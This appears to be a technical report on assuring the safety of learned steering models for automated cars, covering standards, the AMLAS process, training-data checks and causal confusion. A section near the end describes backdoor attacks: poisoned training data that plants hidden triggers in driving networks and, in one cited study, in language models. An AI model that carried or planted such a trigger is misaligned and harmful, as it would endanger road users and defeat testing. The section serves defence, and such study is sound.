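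ISO's document leaves manufacturers of steering models with much to work out. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover deep neural networks in detail. It also assumes the vehicle's hazard analysis is already done. Nolte and colleagues found that it requires a traceable link from that analysis to the AI component but gives no method for making one. The Serbian standards register has listed the document as due for revision since February 2026.

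Nolte and colleagues use an invented case, in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, to show how a training data requirement could be traced back to a possible collision. At the level of behaviour, the hazard is that the car follows its lane too fast to stop, whatever kind of software it uses. The ISO 21448 analysis then shows that the specification omits hidden areas where somebody might be standing. The triggering condition is a person in such an area. For a learned model, one remedy is to require labelled hidden areas in the training data, although the example doesn't settle how many would be enough.

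Two further documents deal with the whole system. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, or ISO/TS 5083, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to operation. It describes a layered safety case and ways to set criteria for acceptable risk, and an annex applies the AI guidance to automated driving. It exempts systems that were already in operation or development when ISO published it in April 2025, so it may not cover some of the cars now closest to approval. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, focuses on the safety case. It lists the subjects the case must address and calls for independent assessment, but does not set a driving test or a pass mark. A manufacturer can use it to look for missing claims, which are harder to find with the other documents because each covers only part of the problem.

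### AMLAS, from the hazard to the road

None of these standards gives a complete method for arguing that one trained component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York provide one in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages that run alongside development, each with activities, documents to produce and a template for the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the process to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that it yields 34 pieces of evidence.

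In **scoping**, the team starts from the car's hazards and assigns a safety requirement to the learned component. A steering model might be required to plan a path that keeps every wheel inside the lane unless the car is changing lanes or avoiding an obstacle. The requirement should make sense whatever technology does the steering. It can be less demanding if a separate, conventional component would catch an error. It can also be less demanding if a human driver would catch it, provided the team allows for people's tendency to trust automation too much. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct, so the wider safety case has to show that they are.

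In the **requirements** stage, the team turns this into quantities it can measure on the model. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres free on each side. The team might require the planned path to stay within 0.4 metres of the lane centre, leaving the other 0.4 metres for wind, road slope and controller errors. Hawkins and colleagues require targets for both performance and robustness, and say both should reflect the harm an error could cause. They note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters less than misreading it as 70. Similarly, a steering error towards a lorry matters more than an equal error towards an empty hard shoulder. To check the requirements, the team can simulate a car that only just meets them and see whether it stays in its lane.

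The **data** stage sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and checks the recordings against them. Completeness is hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. In one of the guidance's examples, a system has to recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. Few practical datasets could cover them all, so the team has to identify the missing combinations and explain why they do not matter. The team also divides the data into three sets, for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for independent verification. The people who assemble the verification set look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep their material from the developers, who could otherwise fix the individual examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

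During **learning**, the developers train several candidate models, test them on data withheld from training, and record why they chose one. They may face a trade-off, for example if one candidate holds the lane better in bends and another in poor light. If no candidate meets the requirements, the developers have to return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images in bright sunlight or to reconsider the requirements.

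For **verification**, people sufficiently independent of the developers must carry out at least one check for every safety requirement, using tests, mathematical proof or both. A proof can look stronger than it is. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network whose output provably stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than 0.06, and note that this reveals little about how it performs in rain. A useful result would have to relate realistic changes in the image to changes in the steering angle. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that formal safety proofs are not a realistic expectation for AI systems as complex as today's driving models, so the evidence has to come largely from data.

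In the **deployment** stage, the team puts the model on the car's own computer and tests it with the real sensors and controls. The team lists the errors it expects the model to make, designs the car to tolerate them, and monitors whether the assumptions behind the earlier evidence, such as a minimum level of light, still hold. Delay matters because a correct steering command can arrive too late. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument around delayed steering and concludes that the existing measures in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for cars that use large language models. Delay is an obvious problem for models that generate text before they plan a path, such as Alpamayo-R1. AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every later update.

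The method suits behaviour cloning well, since Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. They suggest only that parts of it may help with reinforcement learning, which newer steering models also use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that few software tools support the work, a serious problem for a company that retrains often.

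### A worked example: staying in lane in the rain

A manufacturer might claim that "the steering model keeps the vehicle in its lane on motorways in rain". It has to define the terms of this claim before anyone gathers evidence, or it could explain away any failure by saying that the rain was too heavy. The claim might cover mapped motorways without roadworks, speeds up to 100 km/h, and rain up to 10 millimetres an hour, by day or night. "Keeps the vehicle in its lane" might mean that no tyre touches a lane line unless the car is deliberately changing lanes or avoiding an obstacle. The case then splits into four sub-claims. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and no standard prescribes them.

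| Sub-claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the recordings cover motorway driving in rain and contain suitable steering | Counts by rainfall, light, road surface, lane markings and bend; a manual check of sampled steering targets | At least 50 separate drives for each combination that occurs on the mapped roads; no sampled target leads out of the lane | No recordings of heavy rain at night on concrete, or drivers who regularly cut bends in the wet |
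| **Learned behaviour:** the model steers by the lane and the road edge | Experiments that move or remove one feature of a scene and measure the change in path | The path moves with the lane; removing the tail lights ahead shifts it by less than 10 cm | The path follows the vehicle ahead out of the lane |
| **Test results:** the car stays in lane when the model drives | Closed-loop simulation, a sprinkled test track and supervised road driving | No tyre touches a line in 5,000 scenarios chosen by an independent team; matched real and simulated paths agree within 10 cm | A repeatable line crossing, or a simulator that omits reflections from wet tarmac |
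| **Runtime limits:** a separate monitor contains steering errors and detects rain above the limit | Deliberately wrong commands fed to the car on a track; trials in increasing rain | The car stays in lane after every wrong command and begins a safe response before rainfall exceeds the limit | The monitor and the model rely on the same camera, and spray blinds both |

The second row shows why good test results may not be enough. In heavy spray, people often steer by the tail lights ahead, and in nearly all recordings those lights stay in the lane. A network that had learned to follow the lights would therefore match the human drivers closely in an open-loop test. It would also pass thousands of closed-loop scenarios in which the vehicle ahead behaves normally, but it would then follow a lorry on to an exit or across a lane line. An experiment that removes or displaces the lights can expose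 this dependence before a lorry leaves the lane.

In rain, the time available for correction also matters because the tyres have less grip. At 100 km/h, a car pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about half a metre per second. From the middle of the lane described above, its tyres reach the line in less than two seconds. If the monitor takes a second to detect the problem, the controller has well under a second to straighten the car. The acceptance criterion must therefore cover the car's movement as well as the monitor's alarm.

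A defeated sub-claim does not always invalidate the whole safety case. If the data lack heavy rain at night, the manufacturer can record more data or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain. Excluding them is cheaper but makes the case depend more on the runtime sub-claim, because the car must now recognise the excluded conditions and respond before they become dangerous.

The top claim could also fail even if all four sub-claims hold. On standing water, the tyres may lose contact with the road and the car may slide across the line, even though the model planned a perfect path. The case therefore needs a further claim that the car slows down enough to keep its grip, which is the job of speed control. If the steering and speed teams each assume the other has dealt with this, testing the two components separately may not reveal the gap.

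### Whether the model needs parts that engineers can inspect

Developers disagree about how much of this evidence has to come from inside the system. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology, and Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, are among those who argue for separate components, or at least for intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect. Their best reason is that such outputs let engineers locate an error before it makes the car cross a lane line. If the system estimates where the lane lines are, engineers can compare its output with surveyed positions on thousands of wet stretches of road. They may find that the estimate is 30 centimetres out whenever headlights reflect from the surface, even though the car has not yet left its lane there.

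Many developers of end-to-end models argue that only the behaviour of the whole vehicle matters, and that fixed interfaces between components discard useful information. When water hides the lane markings, a person can still steer by the barrier, the texture of the road and the tracks of other tyres. A component that outputs only lane lines then has nothing to output. An end-to-end model can use all of those cues, and may therefore drive more safely.

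The standards literature gives each side some support. Behaviour-level hazard analysis, which Nolte and colleagues recommend, does not require knowing how a car is built. But Burton and McDermid explicitly excluded end-to-end machine learning from their 2023 proposals because, they argued, it raises open issues that need much more research and public debate. Dividing the system into separate components does not automatically solve the problem either. Ullrich and colleagues note that fine-tuning a validated general-purpose vision network for a particular task changes its weights and makes the earlier validation obsolete. Training the parts of a modular system together would create the same difficulty.

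Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, show that a safety case for a learned driving model can be organised around what the whole system does. They build their case for SimLingo, a research model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into driving actions. The claims concern functions such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, which the researchers examine across nine situations, including junctions, overtaking and reversing. The case applies only to driving in the CARLA simulator, and because the work concentrates on instructions, the nine situations do not include ordinary lane keeping. The paper therefore offers a structure for the argument but little evidence for the motorway claim.

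In the rain example, engineers can test three of the four sub-claims without any intermediate output from the model, by checking the recordings, driving the car and testing the monitor. A visible lane estimate makes the remaining claim, about learned behaviour, easier to support, but only if the steering depends on that estimate. An end-to-end model might display the lane correctly on a screen while steering by tail lights. To rule this out, the team would have to shift the internal estimate and check that the path shifted too.

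The case for mandatory inspectable parts is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest, but testing behaviour alone is also a poor choice. Without any evidence about which cues the model uses, the manufacturer has to drive through many more combinations of rain, light, traffic and road surface. It would also struggle to show that a repair had removed a fault and not just the one example that revealed it. A manufacturer that prefers an end-to-end model can supply some of the missing evidence with controlled changes to the scene and an independent lane estimate in the runtime monitor, and it should have to do so if it wants to omit the inspectable parts.

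### Confirmation bias and recorded doubts

Some safety engineers distrust the safety case as a format. In 2011 Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe. Britain had already seen an example with a Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the important dangers and had widely assumed that it was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

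A steering team whose model has driven millions of kilometres without incident could easily make the same assumption. It might choose rain scenarios similar to ones the model has already handled, dismiss a line crossing as a simulator fault, or lower the rainfall limit after a bad result without explaining why. Each decision could look reasonable on its own, and the finished safety case would contain no false statements.

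Defenders of safety cases answer with independent assessment. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence where the danger is greater, from separate datasets up to separate teams or organisations. They also require a log showing how the verifiers kept their data away from the developers. An assessor's formal independence achieves less if the manufacturer selects all the evidence, so for the motorway claim, an outside team should choose the rain scenarios and see every failed run, including those the developers blamed on the simulator.

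Their other answer is to write doubts into the case. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might be false a defeater, and the last column of the table lists four. The team should record them before testing begins, when nobody knows which will be hard to answer, and keep each one open until someone has answered it with evidence. Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to use large language models to write safety cases or find their defeaters. A tool that finds defeaters would help an assessor, but the same technology also lets a team produce a long, persuasive argument with almost no effort, which makes the quality of the writing an even poorer guide to the safety of the car.

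A manufacturer still faces commercial pressure to close doubts after recording them. If the tail-light experiment fails a week before launch, the people responsible for the launch date should not decide whether 15 centimetres is close enough to 10. The manufacturer has to give that decision to someone else who has the authority to delay the release.

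## Checking the training data

An assessor can examine the recordings used to train a learned steering model before looking at the network. These recordings are the closest thing the model has to a written specification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, 2025) describes a shift towards treating datasets as safety-critical in the same way as code. It also finds little published guidance on how to turn a property such as completeness into a measurable limit. An assessor should therefore ask for figures, including how much material the team discarded and why.

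### Coverage of the operational design domain

The developers label each recording with its road type, weather, light and surface, then look for conditions inside the operational design domain that have few or no recordings. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) first ask whether test scenarios taken from recorded driving cover every relevant aspect of that domain. The same question applies to training recordings.

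Totals for single conditions can hide large gaps in the data on their combinations. Suppose a manufacturer has 10 million km of recordings, including 500,000 km at night (5%), 1 million km in rain (10%) and 200,000 km on concrete (2%). Each total looks ample, but if the three conditions occur independently, only 1,000 km combine all of them, and those might come from two or three drives on the same motorway. This is why the minimum in the example of driving in rain was a number of separate drives for each combination, not a number of kilometres.

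UN regulators have received one proposal for assessing datasets. WMG submitted it as guidance in September 2025 to GRVA, the working party that prepares WP.29's rules on automated vehicles. GRVA's *Artificial intelligence in vehicles* (2025) lists the guidance for the session of 22–25 September, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it for a meeting of WP.29's AI group on 2 October. At the GRVA session, WMG's Siddartha Khastgir presented a framework called OASISS, according to University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025). WMG developed OASISS with Wayve, a British company that builds end-to-end driving models and so has an interest in how regulators judge them.

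OASISS has three steps. The first, completeness, checks whether the training and test data include the conditions the car is likely to meet, even those outside its operational design domain. A car that is not designed for snow but will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, needs snow in its data so that it can respond safely. The second step, representativeness, compares how often each condition occurs in the data with how often it occurs where the car will drive. In the third step, the developers explain why any remaining shortfall is acceptable.

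MATT3R's *OASISS micro parameters and the real work of safer autonomy*, a blog post by a company that sells driving data, gives more detail on the scoring. Each item gets a yes-or-no score for completeness, including details such as worn lane markings and glare on the windscreen. For representativeness, developers sort conditions into bins and calculate how far the dataset's distribution diverges from that of real driving. MATT3R recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If 1% of a city's driving is in snow and the dataset contains no snow, the divergence is about 0.005, which looks almost perfect, but the completeness check would show that snow is missing.

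The framework is useful for finding gaps in the data and making the manufacturer explain them. The University of Warwick claims too much when it says the framework will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough to operate, because the first two steps measure only which scenes the data contain, not how well the human drivers steered in them or what a network learned.

### The arithmetic of rare events

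Some gaps will remain however carefully the team plans its routes. If an event occurs at a steady average rate, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the expected number in a dataset is

λ = distance × events per km

and the probability that the dataset contains none is e^(−λ). In 10 million km, an event that occurs once per 100,000 km has λ = 100, so the developers can expect about 100 examples and will nearly always get between 80 and 120. For an event that occurs once per 10 million km, λ = 1. The dataset then lacks the event altogether with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Collecting 30 million km instead would reduce this to 5%, but the expected number of examples would still be only three.

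Real events often come in groups, which makes it more likely that the data contain none. Black ice might cause five skids on one cold night and none for the rest of the winter. If an event with the same average rate always occurs in groups of five, 10 million km contain 0.2 groups on average, and the probability of having none rises to 82%.

Rare events can matter together because there are many kinds, even if any one kind may not matter much. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each occurring once per 10 million km. About 370 of them will be missing from a dataset covering 10 million km. A car will meet one of the thousand every 10,000 km on average, and one of the missing kinds about every 27,000 km. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each covering 200 km a day, would meet missing kinds about seven times a day.

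A model trained on examples of steering around boxes and ladders may well steer around a sofa, even if the training data contains none. The manufacturer cannot confirm this from the recordings alone, so it needs evidence from experiments on the trained model.

### Choosing recordings instead of adding more

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. At that rate, even the 80,000 hours of driving data used to train Alpamayo-R1 would contain less than 24 hours of them.

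Extra driving data of the same kind also improves some manoeuvres more than others. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that, as its training dataset grew, a simple end-to-end system improved at markedly different rates on lane keeping, lane changing and turning. Another million kilometres of motorway driving may therefore do little for a model that turns badly. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding rare scenarios works better than adding scenarios at random.

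*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called MOSAIC for choosing training data. MOSAIC divides the recordings into groups and estimates how much adding data from each group would improve each measure of driving. It then repeatedly adds data from the group with the largest estimated gain. On a combined score for compliance with driving rules, MOSAIC beat a range of other selection methods with up to 80% less data. This is good evidence that total distance driven is a poor measure of a dataset. But because MOSAIC selects data to raise the score, it may leave out recordings that matter only for something the score doesn't measure. An assessor should find out which score the developer used to select the data.

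Deliberately selecting training scenes conflicts with keeping the data representative. A training set with ten times the usual share of sharp bends would do badly on the second OASISS step, although it might produce a better steering model. Requiring representative data makes more sense for testing, because the manufacturer uses test data to estimate how often the car will fail on real roads. Developers should be free to over-represent rare scenes in training as long as they record by how much, and they can justify the choice in the third OASISS step.

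### Synthetic scenes and targeted collection

When recordings of a scene are scarce, developers can generate more. The research model in *FPD-Drive* (2026) had about 240,000 scenes from public datasets, mostly of common driving patterns. For an enhanced version, the developers generated another 158,800 scenes, about 40% of the enlarged set. Nearly 99% of the generated scenes were left or right turns, which the original data covered thinly. The developers specified the layout of many objects by hand, had an AI model generate the video, and used another AI model as an evaluator.

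Developers can also generate scenes that target a particular model's weaknesses. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* describes a method in which developers train a simplified copy of a driving model. The copy makes it practical to calculate which traffic situations would make the original fail. Developers then turn those situations into images and continue training the original on them. The paper also cites a test called Challenger, in which generated cut-ins, sudden lane changes and similar hazards raised the collision rates of leading end-to-end models by up to 26 times. Part of that increase may come from the unfamiliar look of generated video rather than the hazards.

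Synthetic data can fill gaps in the training set, such as the 370 missing kinds of event in the example above, but only those that developers think of or that the generator happens to produce. A generated scene also has no human driver, so the correct path has to come from a rule, another model or a person, and a mistake there will recur in every copy of the scene. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) warns that virtual data need careful calibration to keep behaviour realistic and prevent drift from real-world dynamics. The images can also be distorted, as PilotNet's lampposts were. To find out whether synthetic scenes help, a team can train the model with and without them and compare the two versions on real recordings from routes not used in training.

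Targeted collection avoids the problem of artificial images by sending drivers out on wet nights, or to towns with unusual junctions, to record real images and real steering. However, safety, cost and law prevent the manufacturer from staging dangerous encounters in large numbers. Drivers on these assignments may also be more careful than usual, which is good for training but makes the recordings a poor guide to how other traffic behaves. Neither method shows how often an event occurs, so the manufacturer also needs unselected recordings of ordinary driving.

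### The driving that the model copies

A dataset can cover every road and still contain bad driving. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's engineers had added that behaviour deliberately, but a network could learn it by copying drivers who roll through stop signs.

Steering habits are harder to notice because any one instance is rarely dangerous. Suppose 60% of drivers take a bend in the middle of the lane and 40% cut it by 50 centimetres. A model trained with squared error will tend towards the average, which is 20 centimetres inside the centre. The limit in the motorway example is 40 centimetres from the lane centre, so that habit alone would use up half the margin.

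An assessor can use software to compare recorded speeds with the limits on a map, find stop lines where the vehicle did not stop, and measure the distance to the lane lines in every bend. People then need to review a sample, because these measurements leave out context. For example, a driver who crosses a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry may be driving well, and a team that deletes every illegal clip will remove the examples of how to do this. It is better to label such clips and keep the justified ones. The assessor should also review a sample of the deleted clips.

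The law also varies from place to place. Most American states allow a right turn at a red light after stopping, while many other countries forbid it. A manufacturer that pools recordings from 25 countries has to check each clip against the law where the car will be sold.

Recordings of people taking over from a driver-assistance system are valuable because they show situations that the existing model handled badly, but they need particular care because the driver may have reacted late or too sharply. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) treats such takeovers as imperfect examples. Its method trains a separate scorer to choose among possible paths and uses the scorer to improve the driving model. The paper compares this method with copying the takeovers directly. Its test set has 596 scenes from takeover recordings, of which 41% are cut-ins and 32% junctions. None of its five categories is ordinary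 lane keeping. People are quick to take over when a car cuts in front of them but may never do so when the model drives 20 centimetres off centre, so takeovers are poor evidence about slow drift.

### Clocks and cameras

Training data can be wrong even when the driving was good if the clocks in the car are not synchronised. If the recorder stamps each steering value 0.2 seconds late, every image is paired with the command from 0.2 seconds earlier, and the network learns to steer late. At 100 km/h the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. At the start of a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it would point about 0.6 degrees away from the lane's direction and drift towards the outside at roughly 30 centimetres per second until something corrected it. An open-loop test on recordings from the same cars would not reveal the error, because those recordings would contain it too.

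Engineers can detect a delay between the steering signal and the camera images by comparing both with a gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning. The steering signal, the movement of the image and the gyroscope reading should all change together. Engineers should also check each camera's mounting angle. If a knock turns a camera by one degree, a point 30 metres ahead appears about half a metre from its true position. Averages over a large fleet can hide one faulty car, so an assessor should see the results for each vehicle.

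### Keeping test routes separate

Video recorded at ten frames a second contains long runs of nearly identical images. If developers divide frames at random between training and testing, almost every test image will have a close copy in the training set, and the model can score well by memorising. Developers therefore have to keep all the frames from a drive in the same set, and preferably all the frames from a road.

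Even in research datasets, the test data can come from the same places as the training data. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that draw a map of lane lines and road edges from sensor data in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. In nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, more than 80% of the validation and test samples lay within five metres of a training sample. When the researchers separated the data by location, the networks performed considerably worse. A steering model tested on the roads it was trained on might similarly recognise a particular bend from the buildings beside it.

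Commercial development creates a slower form of the same problem. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a "data flywheel", in which a team finds the model's mistakes, corrects the labels, retrains the model and puts it back on the road. They report that Tesla's has taken in more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Over that distance, an event that occurs once per 10 million km should have happened about 1,450 times, but it helps only if a person or software selects it for training. The process repairs known faults efficiently, but once a failure on a test route enters the training data, that route no longer tests anything new, and the team has to replace it.

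### Records of where the data came from

An assessor can make these checks only if the manufacturer has kept records. The records for each clip should show the vehicle and its sensors, the date and place, who labelled the clip, why the team selected it and which versions of the model were trained on it. If engineers later find a timing fault in 40 cars, they can then list every affected clip and every model trained on one. Records of rejected clips matter as well, because a team could otherwise make a dataset look cleaner by dropping clips of roads where its model performs poorly, without disclosing it.

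WP.29's AI group lists poisoned data and distribution shift under data management in its May draft, as summarised in UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June, Canada submitted wording that describes bias as systematic disparities in performance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An example would be a steering model that holds its lane less well on rural roads than in cities. A later working draft calls data a safety-relevant engineering artefact, which would give recordings the same status as other parts of the design.

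The most specific suggestion is to check every data risk in the draft against nine properties from ISO/PAS 8800. GlobalAutoRegs lists them as accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Developers would also monitor whether the roads still matched the data, and would re-evaluate the safety argument if they didn't. An assessor would need to interpret the list broadly, since a recording can be accurate and still show a driver cutting a corner. The suggestion would not be binding yet, because the group is still preparing a formal document for WP.29's session in June 2027.

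### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

The faults described so far can all arise by accident. In data poisoning, somebody deliberately alters or adds training examples to change how the model behaves. This may make the model worse in general, which testing has a fair chance of revealing. It may instead plant a hidden trigger, which is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern appears.

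Researchers have demonstrated such triggers in driving models. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, retrained a finished network that steered a simulated car. The car drove normally until a chosen image appeared at the roadside, then steered off course. The attack did not require the original training data, so a trigger can also enter through a supplier that modifies a model. Han, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned the training data of networks that find lane lines and used ordinary roadside objects as the trigger. The attack also worked on real vehicles. In one version the labels on the poisoned images were correct, so a reviewer who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong.

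A small number of poisoned examples can affect a model even when the training dataset is large. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could install a trigger in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more text. The number may be quite different for driving video, but a manufacturer should not assume that a few hundred bad clips among millions are harmless.

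Ordinary test drives are unlikely to expose a trigger. More driving gradually makes an encounter with a rare natural event more likely, but an attacker can choose a pattern that never occurs on the test routes, however far the car drives. Good results without the trigger don't help rule out an attack either, because the attack is designed to keep behaviour normal when the trigger is absent.

The first safeguard is to control who can change the recordings. The manufacturer can store a digital fingerprint of each file, log every change and have a second person approve new sources. To check the trained network, engineers can look for groups of training images that produce unusual internal activity, search for small image changes that turn the steering in the same direction across many different scenes, or compare the network with one trained on a smaller set of trusted recordings. Each method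 can find some kinds of trigger, but researchers have repeatedly designed new triggers that evade known methods.

Many newer steering models start from a general-purpose network that another company trained. The manufacturer may have complete records of its own driving data but none for that network. This is a clear case of supply-chain risk, which GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain proposed adding to the WP.29 list. Without the supplier's records, the manufacturer has to rely on tests of the finished network, and no such test can prove that a model of this size contains no trigger.

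## Checking what the network learned

A network trained on good recordings can still learn to steer by the wrong cues, a problem researchers call causal confusion. In recorded driving, many things accompany the right steering command without being the reason for it, such as the tail lights ahead or the way the car was already turning. A network that steers by one of these cues can closely match human drivers on recordings, but steer wrongly on a road where the cue does not accompany the right command.

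### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the road and dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for the second network. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light alone. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network brakes, and the network brakes only when the light is on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. The second network has less information but drives better because it has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake.

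Probability notation makes the mistake precise. In the recordings,

P(driver brakes | light on) ≈ 1

If a mechanic rewires the light so that it stays on, a human driver brakes no more often than before:

P(driver brakes | do(light on)) = P(driver brakes)

Here "do" means that somebody set the light. The first line only describes what happened when the light was on. Training on recordings fits the first probability, but safe driving depends on the second. Recordings alone cannot in general distinguish the two, so engineers have to change something and observe the result.

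De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simple tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. For each task, they trained the same network design twice on the same demonstrations. One version also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Every network predicted unseen demonstrations almost perfectly. With enough demonstrations, the networks without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score, while those with it needed far more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the network given the number had a lower prediction error but played worse.

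They also reproduced results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving networks in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a history of the car's positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

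A developer who chose by the first row would pick the model that drives worse. The collision counts varied widely, so the exact ratio means little, but the same model did better on all three driving measures.

To keep a network from relying on misleading cues, de Haan and colleagues trained it to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different subsets to find the one that scored best. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so they estimated each input's contribution by regression rather than testing them all. This took only tens of trial runs in the simplest tasks. But they had planted the misleading cue themselves, and the method works best when each input represents one meaningful feature, which a camera pixel does not.

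### Standing still and copying the last command

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) reports causal confusion in the CARLA simulator. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. In the training data, a car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still in the next frame, so the network can learn that zero speed means no throttle. Once the car stops, it may never start again. The paper calls this the inertia problem and counts a trip as a case if the car stood still for at least eight seconds before time ran out, without trying to accelerate.

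More data of the same kind made the problem worse. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, a network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. A network trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Timeouts can have other causes, but the separate count of inertia failures also rose with the amount of data. The larger dataset reduced the share of traffic lights crossed on red from 47% to 27% in familiar conditions, but raised it from 64% to 78% in the new town and weather. All the recordings came from one simulated town with 2.9 km of road, so the extra 90 hours added little variety.

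Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to pick up visual signs of motion. Success in the empty new town rose from 66% to 90%, although some cars still failed to restart.

A steering network can learn to repeat its last command instead of responding to the road. Two steering commands a tenth of a second apart are nearly equal, so a network that can work out its last command from a series of frames or the car's recent motion can repeat it and be almost right. But it will be wrong where a bend begins or an obstacle appears. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this "copycat problem" as a specific and widespread form of causal confusion. Removing all history is a drastic remedy, because one image does not show how fast a cyclist is moving. *Prioritizing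 Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists several less drastic ones, including PrimeNet, a design that gives a network that sees several frames the prediction of another network that sees only one.

### How small errors compound

A steering error also changes what the model sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how fast the resulting loss can grow. Suppose a drive has T decisions, and the model decides wrongly with average probability ε in the situations that human drivers reach. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. Until its first mistake, the model sees what the human would have seen. After that, it may face situations the recordings do not cover, and in the worst case every remaining decision has a loss of 1.

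A first mistake at step t therefore costs at most T − t + 1. If mistakes are spread evenly over the drive,

extra cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Mistakes could instead cluster at the start, where they do the most harm. An average rate of ε over T steps leaves room for a total probability of εT, and if all of it falls on the first step, the mistake affects all T steps:

extra cost ≤ εT × T = εT²

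A model that decides correctly 99.9% of the time on human recordings has ε = 0.001, and one minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600. Under the general bound, the model could drive badly for 360 of the 600 steps in the worst case. If its mistakes are evenly spread, the limit is about 180.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to train the model on the situations that its own mistakes produce. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

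1. Train the model on human driving.
2. Let the model drive and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have a human supply the right command for each of them.
4. Add these examples to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

If the resulting model has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ uεT

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if an expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the same example the limit is 0.6u. If an expert can always repair a mistake within a second, u is about 10 and the limit is about 6. If one mistake can put the car in a ditch, u may be close to 600, and the limit returns to 360. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a fixed term and assumes enough rounds of training.

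Ross and colleagues tested DAgger by steering a kart at fixed speed in a racing game, on a track that floats in space. With ordinary imitation learning, training on more laps by a human player did not improve the steering, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The obstacle to using DAgger on a public road is that somebody has to give correct steering commands while a faulty model controls the car.

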